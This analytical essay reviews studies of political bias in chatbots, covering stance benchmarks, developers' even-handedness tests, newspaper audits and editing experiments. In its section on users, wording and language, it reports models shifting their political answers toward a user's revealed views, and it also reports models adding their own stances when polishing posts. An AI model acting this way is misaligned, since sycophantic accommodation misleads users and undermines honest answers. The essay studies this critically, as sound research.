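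$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the judge's labels in that category that are right and $R$ is the share of the true cases that the judge finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over the categories. The best judge, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 0.77, or 0.88 with "only" and "mostly" merged. It almost never took a text in favour for a text against. So the direction of a stance is fairly safe in these results, while the line between a one-sided text and a slightly hedged one is less so.

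The scores are probably slightly too high, because Röttger and colleagues picked the best of 104 combinations and reported its performance on the same 500 answers they had used to pick it. Llama-3.1-70B was also one of the models they were testing. Random errors by a judge mostly add noise, but a judge that tends to mistake plain description for support would shift all the models' measured stances in the same direction and make the models look more alike than they are.

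Some studies have less evidence that their judge model is accurate. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted IssueBench to Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Two human coders were given 540 answers to code but hadn't finished when the paper came out. Until they do, nobody knows how well the judge handles Swedish political prose. The judge also belongs to the same family as one of the six models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

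### From labels to a score

Bruinsma and colleagues turn the labels into numbers, from +2 for only pro to −2 for only con, and average them. If $n_1$ to $n_5$ are the numbers of answers in the five stance categories, a model's position on an issue is

$$b = \frac{2n_1 + n_2 - n_4 - 2n_5}{n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4+n_5}.$$

For example, when xAI's Grok 4.3 wrote about whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, the judge classified 11 texts as only pro, 1 as mostly pro, 25 as neutral, 17 as mostly con and 20 as only con. This gives a position of −34/74, or about −0.46. The calculation excludes three refusals, which have no position.

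An average like this is easy to misread. Suppose three models each answer 100 requests for a text about whether abortion should be legal:

| Model | Only pro | Neutral | Only con | Refusal | Mean position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Models A, B and C all have a mean stance score of zero. Model A always gives both sides of the argument, model B almost always refuses to write the text, and model C writes a one-sided text whose side depends on chance or on how the user phrased the request. Scoring refusals as zero instead of dropping them wouldn't change any of the means. The standard deviation distinguishes model C from the other two, and the refusal rate distinguishes model B, so a study should report both, or the whole distribution.

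In IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues avoid the mean by counting a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its answers fall in one of the six categories. This rule can also miss a strong lean. A model whose answers were 45% only pro and 45% mostly pro would have no clear stance, even though 90% of its answers favoured the same side.

### Default stances and requested stances

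Röttger and colleagues tested eight models from late 2024: two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen 2.5, two of OLMo 2, and GPT-4o-mini. Under the neutral framing, every model had a clear stance on at least 70% of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini had a clear stance on 180. Its texts were mostly or only favourable on 67 of these, neutral on 69, and mostly or only critical on 44.

Many of these stances are unobjectionable. About 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, and the model wrote against domestic violence and racism almost every time. It rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion. But it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, an issue that divides Americans. No prompt had asked for a favourable text.

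The positive and negative framings show whether a user can get a text that opposes the model's default stance. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote positive texts on request for 167 issues and negative ones for 197. Part of the gap must come from issues like domestic violence, which most people wouldn't want a model to praise. The two weakest models followed the request on roughly 58% of issues. On 86 issues, GPT-4o-mini's typical answer to a request for a negative text included something positive. A default stance also affects users who ask for the opposite. The more one-sidedly GPT-4o-mini praised something by default, the less often it would write a purely negative text about it (a correlation of −0.65 across issues).

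The models' stances differed very little. Röttger and colleagues compared the models' stance distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Averaged over all issues, even the two least similar models were only 0.02 apart. The largest disagreements concerned Chinese politics. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly wrote favourably about China's political system and neutrally about its internet restrictions, while the other models were more critical of both.

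For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered yes or no on the website iSideWith. They scored both the voters and the models' texts on each issue as the share in favour minus the share against. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On half the issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. For example, Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models scored about −0.5.

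I would trust the direction of this result more than the distances. The voters volunteered to take an online quiz, and the result compares a share of voters with a share of texts, which are different measures. A model that mildly favoured a policy in every text would score +1, the same as a party whose voters all strongly backed the policy.

### Why "pro" does not mean "left"

Sweden has eight parties in parliament, so researchers there can't place stances on a single scale from Democrat to Republican. Bruinsma and colleagues took 97 policy proposals from three popular voting advice quizzes, which match voters to parties, and added ten of their own. They translated 77 of the IssueBench templates into Swedish and collected about 148,000 texts from six models in July and August 2026. Each model answered each prompt once, with randomness set to zero, so the variation in the results comes from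 the templates.

OpenAI's GPT had a clear stance on 84 of the 107 issues, but 77 of those stances were neutral. Grok's texts were mostly one-sided in favour on 50 issues, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's were on 38. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large were in between. No model had a clear stance against any issue.

The proposals point in different political directions, so this support doesn't by itself show a lean to the left or right. The list includes both "Lower taxes" and "A wealth tax should be introduced", and a model that supported every proposal would agree with every party some of the time. On Sweden's law on changing one's legal gender, for example, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on adding a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, so they leaned towards both a reform and the repeal of a reform.

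The prompts may explain the lack of opposition. One of Bruinsma and colleagues' examples of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". Anyone given that assignment would argue for the euro. In IssueBench, the neutral framing is usually just a noun, which leaves more room to disagree. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the lack of opposition may reflect how the proposals are worded and which ones they selected.

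Differences between models are more informative, because all six saw the same wording. Grok differed clearly from the other five. It scored −0.46 on a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, so it leaned conservative whether that meant opposing a proposal or supporting it. On requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. It was also more supportive than the others of deporting dual citizens, banning the burqa in public and imprisoning children.

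Bruinsma and colleagues compared models with parties by averaging the gap between each model's and each party's positions over the 97 quiz proposals. The Social Democrats, on the centre-left, were numerically closest to all six models, with distances between 1.45 and 1.52 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the differences between parties were small, and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Grok was practically as close to the conservative Moderates as to the Social Democrats. Bruinsma concludes in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that one can't say the models support any party.

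A further problem with the distances is that the quizzes have no neutral option, so each party's position is −2, −1, +1 or +2. A balanced text scores 0, which is 1 away from a party with a mild view and 2 away from a party with a strong one, whichever side the party is on. A model that always wrote balanced texts would therefore be closest to the party that most often gave mild answers. For a model as neutral as GPT, the distances may reflect how firmly the parties answered more than the model's politics.

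In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave popular models a candidate quiz from the 2022 election. The University of Copenhagen reported in *Researchers* (2026) that all the models tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. The models came out centrist or left of centre. The Danish and Swedish findings are compatible, because a model can write balanced essays and still name a party when asked to choose.

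### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, and they define bias quite differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions that range from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal version mentions "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative version describes an invasion. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

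- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers on nonpolitical topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets, so we can learn little from it about how often answers to political questions are biased.

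Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model helps both political sides equally, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair take opposing political perspectives. For example, one might ask for an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an argument for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

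| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

In a 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So many models now score above 94% that the test can no longer separate them well. The comparison in the table was also uneven, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed.

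A model can score high for even-handedness and still have a strong default stance. It could write equally good essays for and against gender-inclusive language, yet favour such language whenever the user doesn't name a side. Anthropic's pairs would mostly miss this default, but the neutral framing in IssueBench would catch it. The two tests also score hedging differently. Anthropic treats acknowledging the opposing view as a sign of less bias, and reports that Claude Opus 4.1 does so in 46% of answers. IssueBench counts it as a distortion if the user asked for one side only.

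Both companies used their own model as the grader, so the grader may miss faults it shares with the models it grades. This concern is clearest for OpenAI, because GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the best performers. OpenAI did compare the grader's scores with reference answers, but its own staff wrote those answers to its own standard of objectivity.

Anthropic had other models regrade a subsample. On individual pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. This is some evidence that the grading is consistent, but much of the agreement could be due to chance. If about 90% of pairs pass, as the table suggests, two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Graders trained on similar text can also agree because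 they make the same mistakes.

The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4, the model with the worst score, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer just called the issue complex without doing the task, or in which one side got a clearly better argument. Claude failed such pairs. I think Claude's reading is closer to what most people mean by even-handed, but Llama 4's score of 66% depends on that reading.

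### The Washington Post's thirty words

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* lists the results:

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
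| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave exactly one answer with only right-leaning arguments. If that answer is 3% of the total, there were only about 30 questions, and replacing a few of them could have changed the percentages noticeably.

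Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced models, but their results illustrate the problem with averages. If left-only answers score −1, right-only answers +1 and the rest 0, both models average −0.07. Yet Gemini nearly always presented both sides, while Grok did so in about a quarter of its answers. Grok gave only right-leaning answers on trans rights, which fits its Swedish texts about legal gender.

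The main criticism of the test is that the *Post* told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level. Few users do this, and 30 words leave little room for a second view. A critic who reran the test got similar results under the original instructions. GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the instructions. With the same changes, Claude Opus 4.8's share fell from 38% to 17% and then to 9%.

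The critic then removed questions on which few real partisans hold the view the *Post* assigned to their side, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. This lowered the left-only shares to 16% and 0%. The step is reasonable, but it changes the questions rather than the format, so the drop shouldn't count as evidence against short answers.

An answer can present both sides and still favour one. When the critic's judges looked for any sign of favouring one side in the remaining answers, 73% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of Claude's leaned at least slightly left. The judges were newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also made the two models being judged. The word limit seems to have worked much like a forced choice, showing which side the models would argue if they had room for only one but greatly exaggerating how one-sided their ordinary answers are.

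### Stances that a model adds while editing

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether a chatbot's opinion gets into a post when the user only asks it to polish the writing. They gave nine models posts and arguments that people had written on 13 topics, including abortion, gun control and atheism, and told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning.

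Each text received a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) based on its similarity to human texts with a known stance. If a post scores $x$ before editing and $y$ afterwards, the edit has shifted its score by $\beta = y - x$. For example, a post that moved from 0.60 to 0.68 would have gained 0.08 but was already in favour. When Google's Gemma 3 edited posts from Twitter, the average score rose on every topic except atheism. Other models gave broadly similar results.

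The posts also covered both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the shift may reflect general enthusiasm rather than politics, since polishing a post often makes it more upbeat. But enthusiasm can't explain all of it, because the shift in favour of abortion shrank and even reversed when Tsirtsis and colleagues put a conservative viewpoint into the instructions.

They also asked each model directly for its opinion on each topic and compared that opinion with how the model shifted the stance of posts when editing them. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in the shifts, and even a well-designed test of stated opinions can't replace a test of edits. On atheism, for example, the models expressed a positive opinion, but their edits shifted posts against it.

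Small shifts could add up if many people on a network edit their posts this way. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled users who repeatedly average their own original opinion with the posts that they read. If everyone uses the editor, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the long-run shift in average opinion is the immediate shift multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)},$$

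where $\lambda$ is the weight that people keep on their original opinion and $m$ is the share of an opinion that survives an edit. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $m = 0.9$, the factor is about 2.9. In simulations on part of the real Twitter network, it reached 8.9 in the most extreme case. These are results about a model of opinion, and nobody has observed such a shift in a real population.

The platform's instructions can matter as much as the language model. Tsirtsis and colleagues used X's published instructions to reproduce the feature with which Grok explains other people's posts, and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. In Grok's explanations, 35% of claims about pro-choice posts supported the author's stance, compared with most claims about pro-life posts. They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. Without the guideline that called for "challenging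 mainstream narratives", the difference between the two kinds of post was no longer statistically significant.

### What an unbiased model would write

Calling a stance biased requires some idea of what an unbiased model would have written. Researchers and developers variously aim for neutrality between political sides, agreement with the public, or agreement with scientific evidence. These targets come apart as soon as one applies them to particular questions:

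| Target | Should abortion be legal? | Are humans warming the climate? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Make the best case for each side | Give believers and deniers equal room |
| Agreement with the public | Reflect how many people hold each view | Reflect opinion polls, even if they depart from the science |
| Agreement with evidence | Get the medical and social facts right, but leave the moral question open | Yes |

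Researchers can measure how a ban on abortion affects women's health, but not how much moral weight a fetus has. Neutrality is a sensible target for the moral question, but it would produce false balance on the cause of global warming. Climate policy involves both kinds of question. Scientists can estimate how far an aviation tax would cut emissions, but voters have to decide whether the cut is worth more expensive flights. A test that lists "the reduction of carbon emissions" as a single issue doesn't separate these questions, so a favourable text might reflect the science or a political preference.

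Whether a model agrees with the public depends on which public is meant, since Swedes and Americans differ, and on what counts as agreement. If 60% of a country favoured legal abortion, a model could match them by always arguing for it, by arguing for it in 60% of its texts, or by reporting that opinion is divided 60 to 40. The second approach would make the model very similar to model C. The Decoder uses public opinion as its standard when it notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. It uses a different standard when it warns that some right-leaning positions in the *Post*'s test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

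The developers' definitions leave open the hardest part, which is deciding beforehand which questions call for balance. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Anthropic made that decision for abortion by training Claude on a character trait that lists abortion rights among the topics on which Claude shouldn't take sides. A balanced answer from Claude about abortion therefore reflects a design choice and is weak evidence of which way the model would lean without that training.

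The United States government has adopted two of the targets at once. President Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies should buy only "unbiased" and "truth-seeking" models, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed*. The order binds only agencies, but companies will probably make the same changes in the products everyone uses. Political pressure hadn't visibly changed most chatbots when researchers ran the political quizzes behind Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, and only Grok had changed much. On abortion, a model can meet both requirements by stating the facts correctly and presenting both moral positions. But on climate change, a model that plainly states the scientific consensus is truth-seeking, yet an official who measures bias by equal treatment of the parties could still call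 it biased.

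## How stances change with the user, the wording and the language

Most of the tests described so far ask a model questions in neutral English, with no information about the user. Real users often reveal their opinions before asking a question, choose words that one political side prefers, or write in another language, and each of these can change the answer. Accommodation is a shift in a model's answer towards the views the user has revealed. It is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users whether or not they are right. Preference optimization probably contributes to it, because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

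### The user

Timoneda (2026) measured accommodation in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* by running 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems and randomly assigning the user's political identity. In the conversations about abortion, the user greets the chatbot, mentions an upcoming election and gives an opinion over several messages. The strongly conservative user wants abortion to be completely illegal, the strongly liberal user wants it to be legal without restrictions, and three others fall in between. All five then ask "So should abortion be legal?" and press twice for a straight answer. In some conversations, the user reveals nothing and starts with the question. The other topics were climate change, Catalan independence, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza.

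Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each answer took a position. "I can't take sides, but here is what each side says" counts as a refusal, whereas an answer that both sides have real merit counts as a position in the middle, because the system presents it as its own view. The judges scored positions on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda leaves refusals out of these scores and reports them as a separate result. This gives five types of behaviour:

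| Type | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engager | Answers most users and moves towards their views | GPT-5.5 on abortion |
| Abstainer | Refuses nearly everyone | Gemma 4 on abortion |
| Selective abstainer | Refuses most users but answers one group much more often | Claude Opus 4.8 on abortion |
| Conditional engager | Usually refuses, but moves towards the user's views when it answers | DeepSeek V4 Flash on abortion |
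| Fixed position | Gives nearly everyone the same answer | GPT-5.5 on climate change |

The table below shows the results for abortion. The five users range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and the last column is the average change in stance from one user to the next.

| System | Refusals | Average stance across the five users | Change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | 0.79 |
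| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No answers | – |

DeepSeek's answers changed abruptly. When it answered at all, it gave liberal answers to everyone except strongly conservative users, whom it told that abortion should be illegal in practically all cases. Grok never averaged above 4.05 for any group, so its answers leaned towards restriction even with liberal users.

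Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. Timoneda sees this as unequal treatment, but the script may explain part of it. The strongly conservative user rejects every exception to a ban, and medical emergencies such as ectopic pregnancy give a model a factual reason to object. When this user summed up their view before the test question, all of Claude's replies argued for exceptions. An answer that supports a ban with narrow exceptions scores about 2, so a reply that disagrees with this user can still look like a move towards their view.

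Scoring refusals as 5, the midpoint, would hide most of these differences. DeepSeek's change per step would fall from 1.53 to 0.36 and Claude's from 0.30 to 0.02, so both would appear centrist and consistent across users. But leaving refusals out also has a drawback, because DeepSeek's figure is based on only 178 answers, and the conversations that produced them may be unusual. Filling in the missing answers in the least favourable way leaves only GPT's accommodation on abortion. Timoneda also tried a milder assumption, that switching the user's politics in a given direction can add answers but not remove them. The gap between strongly liberal and strongly conservative users is then at least 7.8 points for DeepSeek, 3.3 for Grok and 1.2 for Mistral, while Claude's could be zero.

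The check on the judges was also limited. Timoneda compared their scores with hand-coded answers from an earlier GPT model, which never argued for restricting abortion. So we don't know how well the judges score anti-abortion answers.

On climate change, an answer scores 10 if it states that humans are the main cause of warming and that warming is a serious threat. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged at least 9.8 even with users who called man-made climate change a hoax. Gemma's answers also stayed close to the science, but it took a position in only a little over half of its answers to sceptics, compared with at least 96% of its answers to other users. Grok averaged 6.78 with strong sceptics. Its answers usually accepted that humans cause warming but played down the danger, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright.

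Accommodation can't fully explain Grok's answers. It averaged 9.64 in its first answers to users who had revealed nothing, but 8.35 with users who strongly accepted the science. Something about the longer conversation seems to have weakened its answers even when the user's views favored stronger ones.

Every system condemned Nazism, even when the user thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. But every system followed the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza. Claude averaged 4.5 with a user who couldn't stand it and 8.2 with one who loved it, and Grok's scores covered almost the whole scale. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a choice rather than an inability to adapt. The pizza results show that these systems can adapt to a user and that they adapt much less on some topics. But training can produce that difference without anyone at the company choosing it.

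The abortion conversations ended with the user asking whether people should have free access to guns, which tested whether accommodation spreads to other issues. Only Grok's answers about guns followed the user's views on abortion, by 0.27 points per step, or about one point between the extremes. This is weak evidence, because the judges' scores for the gun answers correlated at only 0.40 and the effect is no longer significant with Claude as the only judge. Just before the gun question, the user had asked the system to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal. That should have made it easier for a system to apply the user's ideology to guns, yet GPT and Mistral showed practically no spillover.

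Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the test of Grok 4.3. When Grok 3 took a position, it accommodated both sides, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberals. Its answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with strongly liberal users, depending on how often they had pressed it, and 0.83 with strongly conservative users. With refusals scored as 5, the overall averages for the two versions are 5.10 and 4.72, so an audit of average stances would have missed most of the change. The change fits xAI's stated aim of offering an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but the data can't show whether the company intended it.

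In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's stated ideology is enough to change a model's answers when the user gives no opinion on the topic. They placed short biographies before questions from national election surveys, using 2,700 biographies that varied ideology, race, gender, age and education. One, for example, described the user as a liberal Black man in his 40s who finished secondary school. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. The other traits had much smaller effects, so the models responded far more to declared politics than to politics they might have guessed from demographics.

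### The wording

The wording of a question can also reveal a user's political side. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions about the same policy in the vocabulary of opposing sides. One version asks whether Britain should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other asks about assistance to "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation". They gave ten models such pairs on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, both as multiple-choice questions and as open questions with answers of up to 50 words. Three judge models scored the open answers from 1 to 5.

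The effect of the wording is the average stance under one side's terms minus the average under the other side's. It was positive for every model in both formats and averaged 0.74 points. For abortion, it was 0.85 in multiple choice and 0.57 in open answers, and for climate policy it was 1.08 and 0.53. Immigration had the smallest effect (0.33 and 0.23), even though "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" are probably the best-known pair of rival terms. Röttger and colleagues had already found that neutral paraphrases can flip questionnaire answers in no obvious direction, whereas here the direction is predictable from the political slant of the words.

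In some pairs, the change of terms moved the answer from one side of the neutral midpoint to the other:

| Models | Reversals in multiple choice | Reversals in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The 7.3% figure comes almost entirely from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9% of its multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. The 9.8% figure would be anywhere from 7.8% to 20.5% if a single judge did the scoring, depending on the judge. Reversals were rarer in open answers, perhaps because a model writing its own text can hedge or leave out the loaded term, while multiple choice makes it accept or reject a whole sentence.

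A model that reverses its stance when the wording changes isn't always making a mistake. "Unprovoked invasion" implies who started the war, so a careful person might support aid when the war is described that way and hesitate when the other term is used. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as sensitivity to loaded wording, because the terms in a pair don't mean exactly the same thing.

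They also built political premises into questions. One open question asks how immigrants "contribute more in taxes than they receive in public benefits", and its counterpart asks how immigration "depress[es] wages and take[s] jobs from American workers". Premises had an average effect of 1.14 points, which was larger than the effect of terms. In open answers, the effect of premises ranged from 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna to 2.21 for Mistral Large.

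The larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that premises change a model's stance more than terms do. A model that explains how immigration might lower wages may only be answering the question, but a judge will score the explanation as opposed to immigration. In multiple choice, the two premises are separate claims that can both be true, and the open-weight models on average agreed with both sides' claims in about a fifth of topic and country combinations. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore don't report reversals for premises. The open answers do show that models often accept a debatable assumption without challenging it, which matters to users even if the model has no stance on immigration.

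### The language

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For every combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten responding to a neutral request. The position was "religious belief and practice" for religion and "environmental policies" for climate change.

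They converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for and against. The classifier then gave each neutral passage $x$ a score

$$s(x) = 2\sigma(x^\top \hat\beta) - 1,$$

where $\hat\beta$ holds the weights that the classifier learned and $\sigma$ again gives a value between 0 and 1. A score near +1 means that the neutral passage resembles the model's own case for the position, and a score near −1 means that it resembles the case against. Amayuelas and colleagues standardized these scores, averaged them over three embedding models and called the average for each combination the neutral point. The table shows neutral points for eight of the languages, averaged over all 11 models and relative to the average language on that topic.

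| Language | Religion | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | +0.37 | +0.14 |
| Chinese | +0.36 | +0.12 |
| Spanish | +0.33 | +0.08 |
| English | 0.00 | +0.28 |
| Arabic | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| Indonesian | −0.31 | −0.54 |
| Thai | −0.43 | 0.00 |
| Turkish | −0.44 | +0.37 |

Turkish has the lowest value for religion and the highest for climate change, so no language is consistently more favourable or more conservative across topics. Neutral passages in Chinese were closer to the case for religion than those in Turkish or Indonesian, which is not what one would expect from national culture. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points with World Values Survey answers on 11 topics, including religion, and found no significant match, but 16 languages are too few to rule one out. They found no suitable survey questions on climate change.

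The scale compares a model's neutral text with its own arguments in the same language, so the value for Turkish doesn't show that models oppose religion in Turkish. If a model wrote an unusually glowing case for religion in Turkish, its neutral text would look more critical by comparison, even if that text was balanced.

Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in neutral points as the choice of model did, but systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was between the ten neutral passages for the same model, language and topic. This variation hardly changed when Amayuelas and colleagues removed the randomness from sampling. It came mostly from differences between the prompts, such as whether they asked for an editorial or a report.

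Translation may also account for some of the language effect. Claude Opus 4.7 translated every phrase in the prompts once, and all 11 models received the same translations. To estimate how much wording matters, Amayuelas and colleagues measured the effect of using a different word for the same request, such as "regarding" instead of "about". This moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. Language therefore seems to matter beyond word choice, though a second set of translations would be a better test.

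They also applied Anthropic's even-handedness test to the passages for and against each position. Climate change, gender and immigration were the three least even-handed topics for every model, and 60% to 75% of their pairs passed. In nearly all the pairs that failed, the model had given more help to the side arguing for the position. The overall pass rate depends on the judge, but the three judges they compared agreed on which topics were worst.

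Language can also affect how often a model agrees with an opinion. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, took 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, climate change, feminism and atheism and translated them into five languages. They told three models from 2024 that a friend held the opinion and asked for the model's stance. The table gives the numbers for English and Arabic:

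| Model | English: agree | English: disagree | Arabic: agree | Arabic: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 14 | 73 | 96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 39 | 160 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 | 219 | 126 | 195 |

Aldahlawi and colleagues conclude that language influences sycophancy, and that efforts to reduce it may have worked better in English. But the counts for Claude suggest that language mainly affected how often it took a side. Claude did so almost seven times as often in Arabic as in English, but when it did, it agreed at about the same rate (43% in Arabic and 44% in English). GPT-4o mini was more agreeable in Arabic, but it also never disagreed in Spanish while disagreeing 66 times in French, which looks more like an effect of the translated prompts than of culture.

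The design can't separate sycophancy from ordinary agreement either. The opinion belongs to a friend, so agreeing with it is less likely to be flattery of the user. A model that calls climate change dangerous may also just be giving its usual answer. Timoneda's design avoids this problem by keeping the question's wording the same for every user and varying only the views that come before it.

### A default stance or a rule

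One way to read these results is that a model has a default stance on each issue and that context pushes it away from that stance. If $d$ is the default and $c$ the context, the stance that a user sees is

$$s(c) = d + \delta(c),$$

where $\delta(c)$ is the push. On the other reading, the model has only a rule $f$ that assigns a stance to each context, so that $s(c) = f(c)$, and a neutral prompt is one context among many.

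The second reading grew out of Gabriel Simmons's *Moral Mimicry* (2022). Simmons told early language models that they were liberal or conservative and asked them to justify moral judgments. Their justifications drew on the moral foundations that people associate with each side. A model that can argue from either side's morality on request doesn't obviously have a morality of its own. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues extended the idea from assigned identities to signals from the user, and call the result "ideological mimicry". A model that adopts conservative views because the user seems conservative may be misleading them, whereas a model told to play a conservative is following instructions.

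The two readings are hard to tell apart because any rule can be written as a default plus a push, if we call the answer to a neutral prompt the default. The default only explains something if it helps predict what the model will do in other contexts.

Models clearly have a default stance on climate change and Nazism. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral each give a committed sceptic almost the same answer as they give a user who has revealed nothing. GPT's results on abortion also fit a default stance that shifts with the user's politics. Its average score was 6.79 with users who had revealed nothing, rose to 8.40 for liberals, and fell only to the middle of the scale for strong conservatives. Changes in wording also suggest a default, since most pairs of contested terms didn't move a model from one side of an issue to the other.

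DeepSeek fits the rule better. On Catalan independence, its answers averaged 1.74 for strong opponents and 9.81 for strong supporters. When users had revealed nothing, it took no position until pressed, and the few answers it then gave averaged 3.12, which leans against independence. Someone who knew only that default would not have guessed that supporters get an almost unreserved yes. A single number for the default also can't show that Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but not liberals on abortion, or that Claude's willingness to answer depended on the user.

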